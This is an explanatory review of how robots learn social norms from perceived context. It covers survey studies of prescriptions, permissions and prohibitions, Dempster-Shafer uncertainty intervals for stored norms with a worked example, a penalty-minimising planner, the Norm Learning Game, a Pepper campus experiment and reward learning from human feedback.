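# Training robots to map perceived context to the applicable norms

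## How a robot gets from a scene to a norm

Robots that work around people have to follow social norms, most of which apply only in some places and on some occasions. Research on norm learning tries to connect what a robot perceives with the norms that apply, often using data in which people report those norms. *Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan et al., 2026) gives a simple example. A crowded living room may mean a casual gathering, where a robot can serve food or start a conversation. An equally crowded office room may mean a meeting, which the same actions would disrupt. Cleaning can also be acceptable in the living room but not in the meeting. The number and positions of people may be much the same in both rooms, so a robot that detects only these cannot tell what it may do.

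The robot lacks the context, which is everything about a situation that determines which norms apply. Context consists of the setting (a named kind of place or occasion, such as a library or a board meeting), who is present in what role, which objects are there and what people are doing. Roboticists use the word loosely. Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025), in *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, examined 58 robotics papers that relied on the phrase "social context" and found that only four defined it. One definition included the physical environment and the status and roles of the participants. Another covered only the angle at which two agents approach each other.

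### From sensors to action

A robot infers the context from the raw data of its cameras and other sensors, a step called context recognition. The context determines a norm set, the norms that apply in that context, and a planner then looks for an action that completes the robot's task within those norms. *BUSSARD* (Schiffer, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Leibe, 2023) describes a robot with a personal message for an office worker who is arguing with an office mate. The robot should probably wait, but even if it has a norm against interrupting arguments, it will play the message if it mistakes the argument for a chat.

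Designers usually use human reports to build the robot's set of norms. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose that designers first specify the community and the robot's role, for example a nurse assistant in a hospital. They then ask members of that community which norms hold in each relevant context and store the answers as a "Starting Norm Base" before the robot goes to work. Separately, a neural network learns from photos or videos to distinguish a dozen or so broad contexts, such as a hallway, a break room and a patient's room. Later it has to learn finer variants, such as a patient's room with a doctor or a visitor in it. The survey answers do not help with recognition, because people who report that one should be quiet in a patient's room have not explained how to recognize such a room in a camera image.

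A robot might also manage without an overall label for the context. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) sketches a design in which single features trigger norms directly. A chair, someone else's phone or a person giving a speech would each trigger its own norms. Because such features tend to occur together, the norms they trigger might together form the right set. The paper leaves open whether people work this way or recognize the context first.

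*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives two reasons why watching how people behave, without the survey, is not enough for a robot to learn norms. When people obey a prohibition, there is typically nothing to see, so an observer learns little about what a well-behaved community forbids. Common behavior also does not always reflect a norm. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is a norm.

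### What counts as a norm

Malle, Rosen and colleagues define a norm as an instruction, in a given community and context, to perform or not perform an action, provided that enough members both demand this of each other and do it. They write it as a tuple, an ordered list of parts:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is the deontic operator, which marks the action as something to do or to avoid. Its subscript f is the deontic force, or how strongly people demand that others comply. P is the prevalence, or how much the community obeys. For phone calls in a library, S might be the library's users, C the library and A talking on the phone, with a strongly negative force and a high prevalence.

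Norms differ from habits and preferences because people demand that others follow them. Taking milk in coffee is common, but it is only a preference because nobody insists that others do it. Queueing in a coffee shop is a norm because customers expect each other to get in line. People usually demand a norm more strongly when more people follow it, but they sometimes keep demanding a declining norm after many have stopped obeying it.

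A norm can be a prescription (what one is supposed to do), a prohibition (what one must not do), or a permission (what one may do). Deontic force puts all three on one scale, from -1 for the strictest prohibition through 0 for a permission to +1 for the strictest prescription. There is decent evidence that people think in such degrees. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), Malle had English speakers rank some twenty expressions by strength and had others rate a similar list on a ten-point scale. The average ranks and average ratings correlated at 0.98. Participants judged "frowned upon" weaker than "unacceptable," which they judged weaker than "forbidden," and they judged "expected" weaker than "required."

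A planner has to treat each type of norm differently. In the scheme of Malle, Bello and Scheutz, a prescription gives the robot a goal, with a priority that depends on the prescription's force. A permission lets the robot keep a goal it already has, and a prohibition makes it abandon a plan that includes the forbidden action. Because checking every possible plan against every known prohibition could quickly take too much computation, the three researchers suggest that the robot instead compare its goal with the shorter list of prescriptions for the context, and ask a person when it finds no match.

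### Asking people to list norms and to judge them

Much of the survey data behind this approach comes from two tasks reported in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017). In the generation task, 100 online participants each looked at four pictures from a pool of eight: a library, a boardroom, a cave, a beach, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public bathroom and a harvest. They had 60 seconds per picture to type as many actions as came to mind. Some listed what one is allowed to do there, others what one is not allowed to do, and others what one is supposed to do.

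Among the people who listed permissions, 84 percent typed "reading" for the library and 68 percent typed "studying." For the jogging path, 87 percent typed "walking" and the same share typed "running." People also tended to type the most common answers first. The lists for different scenes had little in common. Of the 56 permitted actions made up of the seven most listed for each of the eight scenes, only 5 appeared in more than one scene.

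People leave things out when they list actions. Only 32 percent typed "being quiet" for the library, but the rest probably didn't think silence was against the rules. The detection task avoids this problem by giving participants the actions to judge. 360 participants, again split across the three norm types, each saw four pictures and answered yes or no to 14 actions per picture. Seven were the actions that people in the generation task had listed most often for that scene, and the other seven came from the lists for other scenes. For the library, the permissions taken from other scenes included eating (from the beach), running (from the jogging path) and talking (from the restaurant).

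People accepted a scene's own permitted actions 97.2 percent of the time and the imported ones 66.1 percent of the time. The gap was much wider for the library, at 99 percent against 43 percent, than for the jogging path, at 99 percent against 75 percent. So the setting affects which actions people accept, especially in a restrictive place like a library. But the lists exaggerate how different settings are, since people accepted the imported actions about two thirds of the time even though these had not made the scene's own top seven. A robot that treated an action's absence from the list as a prohibition would therefore be wrong more often than right, at least for actions like these.

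Permissions and prescriptions behave alike in these tasks, and prohibitions do not. Malle, Rosen and colleagues took the ten most-listed norms of each type for the same eight scenes and counted how many were unique to one setting. For prescriptions it was 70 of 80, but for prohibitions only 37 of 80. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, give a fuller set of results, with a slightly different count for prohibitions:

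| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of norms a person listed per scene | 6.4 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Top-ten norms unique to one scene | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| "Yes" answers for the scene's own actions | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| "Yes" answers for imported actions | 51% | 65% | 68% |

Reaction times support the same conclusion. People took about 1.1 seconds to confirm a scene's own prescriptions and 1.3 seconds for imported ones. For prohibitions, they took 1.5 seconds for the scene's own and 1.4 for imported ones, so familiarity with the setting did not make them faster. Malle and colleagues suggest that seeing a place immediately brings its prescriptions to mind, whereas people retrieve a prohibition only when someone considers the action. No beach needs an explicit rule about murder, but some need one about nudity because visitors might well consider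 it.

This complicates building a norm set from a survey. When people list norms freely, they name fewer prohibitions and agree less on each one. Asking about every action the robot can perform should fill gaps, but when asked directly, people are also worse at telling a scene's own prohibitions from ones imported from other scenes. However, a prohibition shared by several settings still holds when the robot mistakes one of them for another.

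The prohibition result held up in a replication with 120 people per norm type, which used the word "forbidden" in case the negation in "not allowed" had slowed people down. The replication also asked some participants what came to mind when they saw each picture. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched a top-ten answer to that question, so the task seems to draw out norms and not just associations. The bigger limitation is that the researchers picked eight distinct scenes, while a robot in an office building has to distinguish a meeting room from a small office, which are much more alike than a beach and a library.

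An action's endorsement rate is the share of people who say that it is permitted, prescribed or prohibited in a setting. Malle, Rosen and colleagues use this rate as an index of prevalence, but it is a rough substitute because some people who recognize a norm may not obey it. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't measure deontic force, so a survey would have to ask about that separately, for instance with the graded expressions from "frowned upon" to "forbidden."

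### Asking people for ratings

The other common data format is the appropriateness rating, a score for how fitting an action is in a given situation. It goes back at least to a 1974 study by Price and Bouffard, which used a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses an extended version from the United States, which crossed 37 behaviors with 15 situations for 555 combinations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each of 555 participants rated 50 combinations, which gave about 40 ratings per combination. A later survey collected ratings of 15 behaviors in 10 situations from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026)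 uses that survey to test whether language models accurately represent how norms vary across societies.

Robotics studies usually show people a picture of a scene with a robot in it and ask them to rate, from 1 to 5, how appropriate a robot's action would be there. *Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2020), for example, uses simulated living rooms.

Ratings capture degrees that a yes or no misses, and a computer can learn to predict them as ordinary numbers, but they don't show the type of norm. In the American data, reading on a downtown sidewalk averaged 4.45 and kissing at the movies 4.57, but the reading may just strike people as odd, while some moviegoers would object to the kissing. High scores are ambiguous too, since an action that everyone welcomes and one that everyone demands can both reach the top of the scale. A robot has to distinguish the two because it may skip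 a welcome action when it is busy but should not skip a required one. Averaging also hides disagreement. A score near the middle can mean that everyone is lukewarm or that people are split.

### Rival ways of learning the link

Researchers disagree about how a robot should learn which norms apply in a context. Sarathy and colleagues store norms under named settings and give each norm an uncertainty interval, which runs from the support it has to the most support it could have given the evidence. Malle, Rosen and colleagues treat the survey as a first draft, which people correct through feedback on the robot's proposed actions. Another approach breaks a setting down into roles, objects and relations, so that a norm can depend on who is present as well as on the name of the place. Tjomsland and colleagues and Karpinski and colleagues train networks to predict people's ratings from the scene,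 without representing norms explicitly.

Pretrained models may also be able to supply the norms, since Strimling and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model from early 2025, estimated the average American rating more accurately than any of the 555 participants. Critics of all these methods object that norms depend on why people are in a place, which a scene does not always show. There is also disagreement about whether robots don't know the norms or fail to see which one applies. *NormAct* (2026) tests this by giving planning models the same scene and goal with no hint, with a hint about the kind of norm involved, or with the rule itself.

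## Storing norms under named settings

The most explicit of these approaches gives a robot a written list of norms for each setting and a measure of how well the evidence supports each norm. The approach began as a theory of how people hold norms. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) proposed that people learn norms flexibly, store them in an organized structure, activate only those that fit the context and keep updating them. They argued that robots need the same capacity. Sarathy and colleagues then designed a format and a learning algorithm for such norms and tested them on answers from their survey about a library and a jogging path. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle extended this work to a simulated agent that learns norms while it moves from a library into a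 boardroom.

### Why keep an explicit list

If a robot stores its norms in a list, an engineer can look up what it has stored about talking in libraries, notice that it is wrong and change that one entry. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle and colleagues point out that a robot trained on rewards or on observed behavior learns only which action is best in a context. It can't explain whether the action is best because of a norm, a habit or convenience. People walk upright, for example, because of their anatomy, not because of a norm. Such a robot also can't detect a conflict between norms, because it has no separate norms to compare. A hospital robot with explicit norms could recognize that answering a patient's question conflicts with keeping quiet at night, and could tell a nurse why it answered.

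Separate lists also keep one setting's norms from distorting another's. In the survey data, 42 percent of people said talking is permitted in the library, and all of them said it is permitted in the boardroom. For walking, 91 percent said it is permitted in the library and 32 percent in the boardroom. A robot that pooled equal numbers of answers from the two rooms would find majorities of 71 percent for talking and about 62 percent for walking, so it would treat talking as permitted in the library and walking as permitted in the boardroom, even though most people didn't say so.

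Keeping each norm separate from its evidence also helps because robots can learn norms from signs, speech or observed behavior. One robot might conclude that talking is prohibited in a library, while another concludes the opposite after seeing a group talk at the checkout counter. If both store their norms in the same format, they can compare how much support each conclusion has. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that two robots could count as agreeing when their uncertainty intervals overlap or have nearby centers.

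Finally, a robot needs a way to record that it has no data on a norm, which a single percentage can't do. A value of 50 percent could reflect disagreement among a thousand people who split evenly, or it could be a default that a programmer chose because there was no data. Sarathy and colleagues use Dempster-Shafer theory because it represents these two cases differently.

### Dempster-Shafer theory

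Arthur Dempster laid the groundwork for the theory in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general account of evidence in 1976. In ordinary probability theory, the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. Dempster-Shafer theory drops this requirement. An example in *Two Theories of Probability* involves an elderly neighbor who hesitantly reports that a house was once the office of a small quarry. The owner of the house doubts the neighbor's memory and gives the report a degree of belief of 0.2. But the owner has no evidence against the report, so he or she gives the denial 0 and leaves the other 0.8 uncommitted.

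The formal version starts with a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, Θ, called the frame of discernment. Here Θ has two members, that the house was an office and that it was not. A mass function m divides a total of 1 among the subsets of Θ and gives nothing to the empty set. Mass on a subset represents evidence that the truth lies in that subset. If the subset has more than one member, that evidence doesn't favor any of them over the others. For the neighbor's report, m assigns 0.2 to "office" and 0.8 to Θ as a whole.

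Two numbers for any claim A follow from the masses:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all subsets B of A

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

Bel(A), the belief in A, is the support that A already has. Pl(A), its plausibility, is the most support A could have, given the evidence against it. Together they form the uncertainty interval [Bel(A), Pl(A)], which is [0.2, 1] for "office" and [0, 0.8] for "not an office". Without any evidence, the interval is [0, 1]. When no mass remains uncommitted, the two numbers are equal and can be used as an ordinary probability.

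Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, distinguish two readings of these numbers, as a representation of the evidence itself and as a generalization of probability. In the second reading, many probability functions are compatible with the evidence, and belief and plausibility are the lowest and highest values those functions give to a claim. They consider this reading better suited to updating. Sarathy and colleagues adopt it too, since they describe the interval as containing the true probability.

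### The norm format and the norm frame

Sarathy and colleagues attach an uncertainty interval to each norm:

N := D_C^[α, β] A

As before, A is the action (or a state, such as being quiet), C is the context and D is the deontic operator, which here is obligatory, forbidden or permissible. The interval [α, β] gives the belief (α) and the plausibility (β) that D applies to A in C. In the paper's made-up library example, the obligation to be quiet has the interval [0.9, 1], the permission to read has [0.8, 0.95] and the prohibition on yelling has [0.9, 1]. An obligation to talk has [0, 0.3], so the agent has good evidence against it. The prohibition on talking has [0.3, 0.6]. The intervals don't measure how strict a norm is, since even a mild prohibition could reach [0.9, 1] if everyone confirmed it.

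A norm frame is a set of norms with the same context and operator. In a library, the prohibitions on yelling and talking belong to one frame, and the permission to read belongs to another. Frames reduce computation because a robot in a library can ignore the norms for every other setting. The learning algorithm also works on one frame at a time.

### Learning from one respondent at a time

The algorithm takes a norm frame and a data set as input. Each item in the data set comes from one source, which can be a survey respondent, a person whose behavior the robot observes, or a sign on the wall. The item contains the source's verdict on every norm in the frame (1 for yes, 0 for no, or a symbol for a missing answer) and a weight for the source's reliability. With survey data, each respondent is one source, and Sarathy and colleagues gave all respondents equal weight. The algorithm then proceeds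 as follows:

1. List every possible string of yes and no answers to the k norms in the frame. These 2^k strings make up Θ. Six norms give 64 strings, and the full set of 14 actions per scene gives 16,384.
2. Put all the mass on Θ as a whole, so that every norm starts at [0, 1].
3. Take the first respondent's answers, d, and go through the norms one by one.
4. For each norm N, set two weights that add up to 1: p1 for what the agent has already learned and p2 for the new answer.
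5. Compute how far the new answers support the norm:
   Bel(N | d) = Bel(N ∩ d) / [Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)]
   Pl(N | d) = Pl(N ∩ d) / [Pl(N ∩ d) + Bel(d \ N)]
6. Mix the old values with the new ones:
   Bel_new(N) = p1 · Bel_old(N) + p2 · Bel(N | d)
   Pl_new(N) = p1 · Pl_old(N) + p2 · Pl(N | d)
7. Store the new values in the frame and move on to the next respondent.
8. After the last respondent, return each norm's belief as its α and its plausibility as its β.

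In step 5, N ∩ d is the part of the respondent's answer in which the norm holds, and d \ N is the part in which it does not. The formulas come from Fagin and Halpern, who looked for the lowest and highest conditional probabilities compatible with a belief function. They use a well-known puzzle to show how their formulas differ from Dempster's rule. Two of three prisoners will die, and the jailer truthfully tells prisoner *a* that *b* is one of them. If *a* is the survivor, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. Depending on how he chooses, the chance that *a* survives lies anywhere from 0 to 1/2, and Fagin and Halpern's formulas give this range. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, which is correct only if the jailer names *b* whenever he can.

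Fagin and Halpern define their formulas only when the belief in d is above zero. Read literally, the pseudocode fails this condition at the start, when all the mass is on Θ and no single string of answers has any belief. A first "yes" then leads to zero divided by zero. The general update equation earlier in Sarathy and colleagues' paper avoids this by computing the conditional values from the new respondent's evidence alone. That evidence puts its mass on d, so a "yes" gives 1 for both belief and plausibility, and a "no" gives 0 for both.

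The weighted mix in step 6 comes from *Conditioning and updating evidence* (Kulasekere, Premaratne and colleagues, 2004). It is meant to let existing evidence keep some of its weight when new evidence arrives. Survey data need a method like this because Dempster's original rule for combining sources has no defined result when one source is certain of "yes" and another is certain of "no," and survey respondents often contradict each other in this way.

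### A worked example

Suppose a robot is learning whether talking is permitted in a library, with p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.1. Three people answer yes, yes and no.

| | α | β | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First answer: yes | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second answer: yes | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Third answer: no | 0.171 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

The first "yes" raises α to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and leaves β at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. The second "yes" raises α to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19. The "no" adds nothing to α or β, so both shrink by a tenth.

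Every "yes" adds p2 to both ends of the interval, and every "no" adds it to neither. Either answer multiplies the interval's width by p1, so after n answers the width is p1 to the power n. With these weights, thirty people who all say yes produce an interval of about [0.96, 1]. Thirty people who alternate between yes and no, ending on a no, produce about [0.45, 0.50]. Both intervals are about 0.04 wide, even though the first group agrees completely and the second is evenly split.

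So the interval's width measures the amount of evidence, not disagreement. Sarathy and colleagues usually describe it this way, but they also write that the uncertainty left after learning reflects imperfect agreement among respondents, which the arithmetic rules out. In their library example, they also mistakenly call the interval [0, 0.3] narrow and [0.3, 0.6] wider, though both have a width of 0.3. Disagreement affects the interval's position. The support for a norm is α and the support against it is 1 − β, and both are well above zero when people disagree.

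A missing answer instead widens the robot's interval. If a fourth person skips the question about talking, the conditional interval is [0, 1] and the robot's interval goes from [0.171, 0.9] to about [0.154, 0.91], because the old evidence loses a tenth of its weight and nothing replaces it. A designer who doesn't want skipped questions to weaken earlier evidence would have to omit the update in those cases.

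### Results for the library and the boardroom

For the simulation, Sarathy and colleagues chose six permissions for each of the two rooms. Reading, listening, talking and walking had survey data for both. Using computers had data only for the library, and drinking had data only for the boardroom. The agent first received answers about the library and then answers about the boardroom, and it always knew which room it was in. (A second agent sometimes confused the two.) It ended up with these intervals:

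| Action | Library: endorsement rate | Library: learned interval | Boardroom: endorsement rate | Boardroom: learned interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1.00 | [0.63, 1.0] | 0.93 | [0.59, 0.95] |
| Listening | 0.96 | [0.61, 0.98] | 1.00 | [0.63, 1.0] |
| Talking | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | 1.00 | [0.62, 1.0] |
| Walking | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] |
| Using computers | 0.95 | [0.60, 0.96] | no data | [0, 1] |
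| Drinking | no data | [0, 1] | 0.72 | [0.44, 0.81] |

The agent stored separate norms for the two rooms, with nearly opposite results for talking and walking. Where it had no data, its interval stayed at [0, 1]. The other ten intervals are all between 0.36 and 0.38 wide, even though people were unanimous about talking in the boardroom and split over talking in the library.

These widths suggest that the researchers set p2 to 1/n, where n is the number of answers. The final width would then be (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 0.36 for 30 answers, the number per setting in the earlier simulation with the jogging path, and approaches 0.37 as n grows. The ends of the intervals also fit. With a width of 0.37, α should be about 0.63 times the endorsement rate, and β should be 0.37 higher than α. For talking in the library, this predicts [0.26, 0.63], close to the published interval of [0.27, 0.64].

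If this inference is right, the width in the table is not much use as a measure of evidence, because a survey of 3,000 people with p2 = 1/3,000 would also end at 0.37. The width tracks the amount of evidence only if p2 stays the same across surveys. Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020) seem to have kept it the same in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, where they used the algorithm to learn what people mean by polite requests such as "Can you get some noodles?" Their intervals were 0.08 wide for norms learned from 74 answers and around 0.27 wide for norms learned from about 37. If p2 is fixed, doubling the number of answers should square the width, and 0.27 squared is 0.07, close to the 0.08 they found.

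An interval that runs from 0.63 times the endorsement rate to 0.37 above that lower bound always contains the rate, so it is also not much of a success that every learned interval does. Sarathy and colleagues use the center of the interval as their estimate of endorsement, but the center is biased toward 0.5 while the interval is wide. For talking in the boardroom it is 0.81, although everyone said yes. A robot can get a better estimate by dividing the support for the norm by all the committed support, α / (α + 1 − β). For talking in the library this gives 0.43, close to the true 0.42.

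For yes-or-no answers from a single survey, a robot could store the same information as two counts, the number of yeses and the number of noes. The Dempster-Shafer format is more useful when the evidence is of different kinds or only partly settles a question. Roboticists later used the format on Pepper, a humanoid robot, and Wen and colleagues could apply the algorithm to politeness without changing it.

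### Limits of the approach

The algorithm gives recent answers more weight than old ones. In the worked example, the answers yes, yes, no led to [0.171, 0.9], but in the order no, yes, yes they lead to [0.19, 0.919]. With 30 respondents and p2 = 1/30, the last person's answer counts about 2.7 times as much as the first's. This makes sense for a robot that works in one place for years, because norms change. Sarathy (2019), in *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty*, argues against hard-coding norms because they can evolve when members enter and leave a society. But the order of respondents in a survey is arbitrary, so the extra weight for the last few people only adds noise.

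Sarathy and colleagues also ran the jogging-path version repeatedly over the same answers in random order and got estimates close to those of a single run. Repetition evens out the effect of order. But if the weights stay the same and the agent carries its intervals over from one pass to the next, a second pass over the same 30 answers would shrink their width from about 0.36 to 0.13, as if 30 more people had replied.

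A more serious limit is that settings are fixed labels with no connection to one another. The agent's interval for drinking was [0.44, 0.81] in the boardroom and [0, 1] in the library, because what it learned about one room had no effect on the other. Even after learning every norm for libraries, it would have none for museums. Each new setting therefore requires a new survey, and the number of intervals grows quickly. Twenty settings, fifty actions and three types of norm require 3,000 intervals. A later system by Olson and Forbus, which also combines evidence with Dempster-Shafer theory, can store a norm without tying it to a place, so the rule against cheating needs only one entry. This helps with norms that hold everywhere, but not with norms that only some settings share, such as libraries and museums.

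More precise labels make the shortage of data worse. The format allows several conditions per norm, and Wen and colleagues used this to separate the place (a restaurant or a friend's house) from the role (whether the listener is a waiter). They had 74 sets of answers, but only about 37 for each place or role and between 17 and 20 for each combination. When they kept only norms whose intervals had a center above 0.81, six remained, and none that they list specifies both place and role. Their intervals are still about 0.5 wide after 20 answers, so even a unanimous "yes" has its center near 0.75, and no norm specifying both could have qualified. The threshold therefore removed the most specific norms because they had too few respondents, however much people agreed on them.

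The simulations also covered only permissions, which people judge more consistently than prohibitions. The agent's "observations" were survey answers rather than camera input, and the researchers supplied the name of the room.

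## Starting from a survey and correcting the robot by teaching

Survey respondents judge a picture of a type of place, not the particular ward or office where a robot will work. Few would think to mention that on one ward the robot needs the chief physician's permission to pick up pain medication. Malle and colleagues therefore treat the survey as a first draft that members of the community have to correct, because they argue that writing out every norm in advance may be too cumbersome.

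For a nurse assistant, the designers would also draw on hospital manuals, training materials and interviews. The robot starts as a program without a body, which people correct in text exchanges and then in virtual reality. They would put a physical robot to work only after it obeys norms reliably and users trust it, and people would keep correcting it after that.

### The starting norm base

Malle and colleagues picture the Starting Norm Base as a cube, with contexts along one edge, actions along another and deontic force along the third. Each cell holds one norm:

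N_k = C_i ↦ D_f(A_j)

This means that in context C_i, the action A_j has deontic force f. A robot that enters a patient's room uses only the slice of the cube for that context, which is the context's norm set. Most of the robot's possible actions have no entry in the slice, and the robot treats them as irrelevant. Since people tend to leave prohibitions out of their lists, some of the missing actions will be ones that respondents would have prohibited if asked.

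The draft also has to distinguish variants of a context. "Be quiet" is a sensible norm for a patient's room, but the robot should answer when the patient asks a question, and it should announce itself when it delivers medication. These norms conflict unless the robot ties the last two to narrower contexts, represented either as combinations of features or as nested conditions. Designers can define some variants in advance, and the robot has to learn the rest on the job. The number of variants can grow quickly. Four yes-or-no features (doctor present, visitor present, patient asleep, night) give 16 variants of one room.

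### Choosing the plan that violates least

An ordinary planner looks for the actions that bring the most reward, usually by reaching the goal quickly and efficiently, whatever the means. Malle and colleagues instead have the robot reach its goal with the smallest total penalty for violating norms, where stronger norms carry larger penalties. The robot gets no reward for complying, because it would then collect endless rewards for all the prohibitions it is not violating at any moment, such as those against the countless ways to crash into objects. They also treat efficiency as a norm, with a mild force of perhaps 0.3, so the robot can weigh it against politeness on the same scale.

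Suppose a robot is carrying medication down a hallway when a visitor asks for directions. It has three norms: answer questions (+0.4), be efficient (+0.3) and never leave medication unattended (-0.9). Stopping to answer violates only efficiency, for a penalty of 0.3. Driving on without answering has a penalty of 0.4, and putting the medication down to walk the visitor to the right ward has a penalty of 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. The robot stops and answers because that plan has the lowest penalty. If a nurse then explains that speed matters more on this ward and the robot raises the weight of efficiency to 0.5, driving on becomes the plan with the lowest penalty.

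Malle and colleagues give no formula for the total cost. Simple addition would let three mild norms of 0.35 each outweigh the strictest possible prohibition. The researchers do suggest using a threshold of deontic force to decide when the robot must consult a supervisor before trading one norm against another.

### The Norm Learning Game

People correct the draft in what Malle and colleagues call the Norm Learning Game. The robot receives a task and proposes a series of actions, and teachers from the community where it will work comment on the proposal. They can correct three kinds of mistakes:

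| Mistake | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong context | The robot takes another room for a patient's room | The teacher names the context and perhaps the features that identify it |
| Missing norm | The robot picks up pain medication without asking | The teacher adds the norm about the physician's permission |
| Wrong deontic force | The robot enters through an open door before announcing itself | The teacher says which action matters more, or uses a graded word such as "required" |

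The game is especially useful for teaching prohibitions, which are hard to learn from watching people and which teachers are less likely to mention unprompted. In a simulation, the robot can propose something forbidden without harming anyone, which prompts the teacher to object. The robot can also compare feedback from all its teachers and ask about inconsistencies.

A nurse can tell the robot what she demands of it, but none of the three corrections records the demand's prevalence, meaning whether enough other people share it and comply with it for it to be a norm.

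In the first version of the game, the robot also doesn't have to recognize the context from images. The teacher tells the robot where it is ("You are at the front desk"), picks new norms from a limited list of actions and gives feedback in a few fixed forms. Malle and colleagues planned a virtual-reality version in which the robot would have to recognize the scene.

Their paper proposed a full test of the method but did not report one. Brown University's list of Malle's publications runs to 2026 and includes several later studies of people teaching robots, but none of the titles mentions such a test. One of these papers, *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023), turns to behavior trees, which are branching structures of checks and actions that a robot runs through repeatedly, and discusses challenges that were still unsolved.

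### Pepper learns places and norms on a campus

In *What am I allowed to do here?* (Ayub and Wagner, 2020), a real robot learned both places and norms from a person on site. Ayub and Wagner steered the robot, a Pepper, through ten locations at Penn State University, two each of five kinds: bathroom, classroom, library, office and kitchen.

At each location, Pepper turned its head from side to side and filmed for about 20 seconds. A neural network pretrained on photos of places converted each image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. Pepper then grouped the vectors into clusters. The first image of a new kind of place started a cluster. If a later image was within a set distance of the nearest cluster's center, Pepper shifted that center toward it. Otherwise, Pepper started another cluster. One kind of place could therefore have several clusters, which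 was useful because the two bathrooms looked very different.

Pepper used the same distance threshold to decide whether it had seen this kind of place before. When a scene was too far from every stored center, Pepper reported an unknown place and asked for its name. Otherwise, a small classifier predicted the name, and the experimenter confirmed or corrected it on a keyboard. (The paper describes a distance *below* the threshold as indicating a new place, apparently by mistake.)

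Networks that learn new categories one after another tend to lose the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Pepper deleted its images after each stop but kept the center and spread of every cluster. It used these to generate artificial feature vectors for the old places, then retrained the classifier on those vectors and the new images.

Finally, Pepper asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether an action was permitted there. It picked the actions at random from a list of six: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. Learning a place took about 58 seconds, and the questions took another 10.

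Pepper was right about four of the five places of a new kind and four of the five places of a known kind, or 80 percent of each. With so few places, this is weak evidence of how well the method works in general, because four out of five is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent.

The norms are even weaker evidence. The experimenter gave all the answers and based them on earlier norm studies, so Pepper did not learn the norms of the people who use those rooms. Pepper also treated each first answer as certain, so a single "no" set the uncertainty interval to [0, 0]. When the experimenter prohibited quiet talking in the first library and permitted it in the second, the interval became [0, 0.5], which still shows no support for permission despite the second answer.

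Such conflicts were common. Pepper asked 30 questions, three at each of ten stops. The published table has 24 intervals, of which 18 are all-or-nothing and six reflect conflicting answers. Since 18 single answers and six pairs add up to 30, Pepper seems to have received two different answers whenever it asked about the same action in two places of the same kind. The experimenter may have varied the answers on purpose to demonstrate the updating.

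Pepper learned that "watching," which means capturing images with its camera, is not permitted in a bathroom. This is a problem for the method itself, because Pepper had to film the bathroom to find out where it was. Ayub and Wagner left it to future work to have a robot act on the norms it learns.

### Learning from instructions and evaluations

Pepper's teacher could only answer Pepper's questions. People who teach more freely both instruct a robot (tell it what to do) and evaluate what it has done. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (Rosen, Hsiung and colleagues, 2022) found that people teaching norms to a simulated robot naturally did both, choosing between them according to how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), Chi and Malle let people teach a simulated robot in a healthcare setting,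 and 89.5 percent used both methods. The teachers adjusted their method to the task's difficulty, the robot's latest action and its progress so far.

A robot that accepts only one kind of feedback would therefore waste some of what its teachers provide. Rosen and colleagues combine the two kinds by representing the norms of a context as a reward function, which assigns a value to each situation the robot can be in. Their algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the robot most likely to behave as the teacher intends.

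*Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), a short companion paper, gives the mathematics. The reward is R(φ(s); w), where φ(s) represents the features of the situation s, such as the type of room, and w represents the weights the robot has to learn. The robot uses its current estimate of the reward to compute a policy π(a | s; w), the probability that it takes action a in situation s. Each kind of feedback then changes the weights differently.

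For instructions, the robot stores every pair of a situation s and the action a_f that the teacher recommended there. It then adjusts w to make the product of their probabilities as large as possible:

L(w) = ∏ π(a_f | s; w)

For evaluations, the teacher gives the robot's action a score f, and the robot adjusts w to reduce

−f · log π(a | s; w)

With a score of +2, the robot reduces this quantity by making the action more likely. With -2, it makes the action less likely, but it can't learn from the score what to do instead. Because the weights are attached to features, a lesson about one room changes the robot's behavior in every room of the same type.

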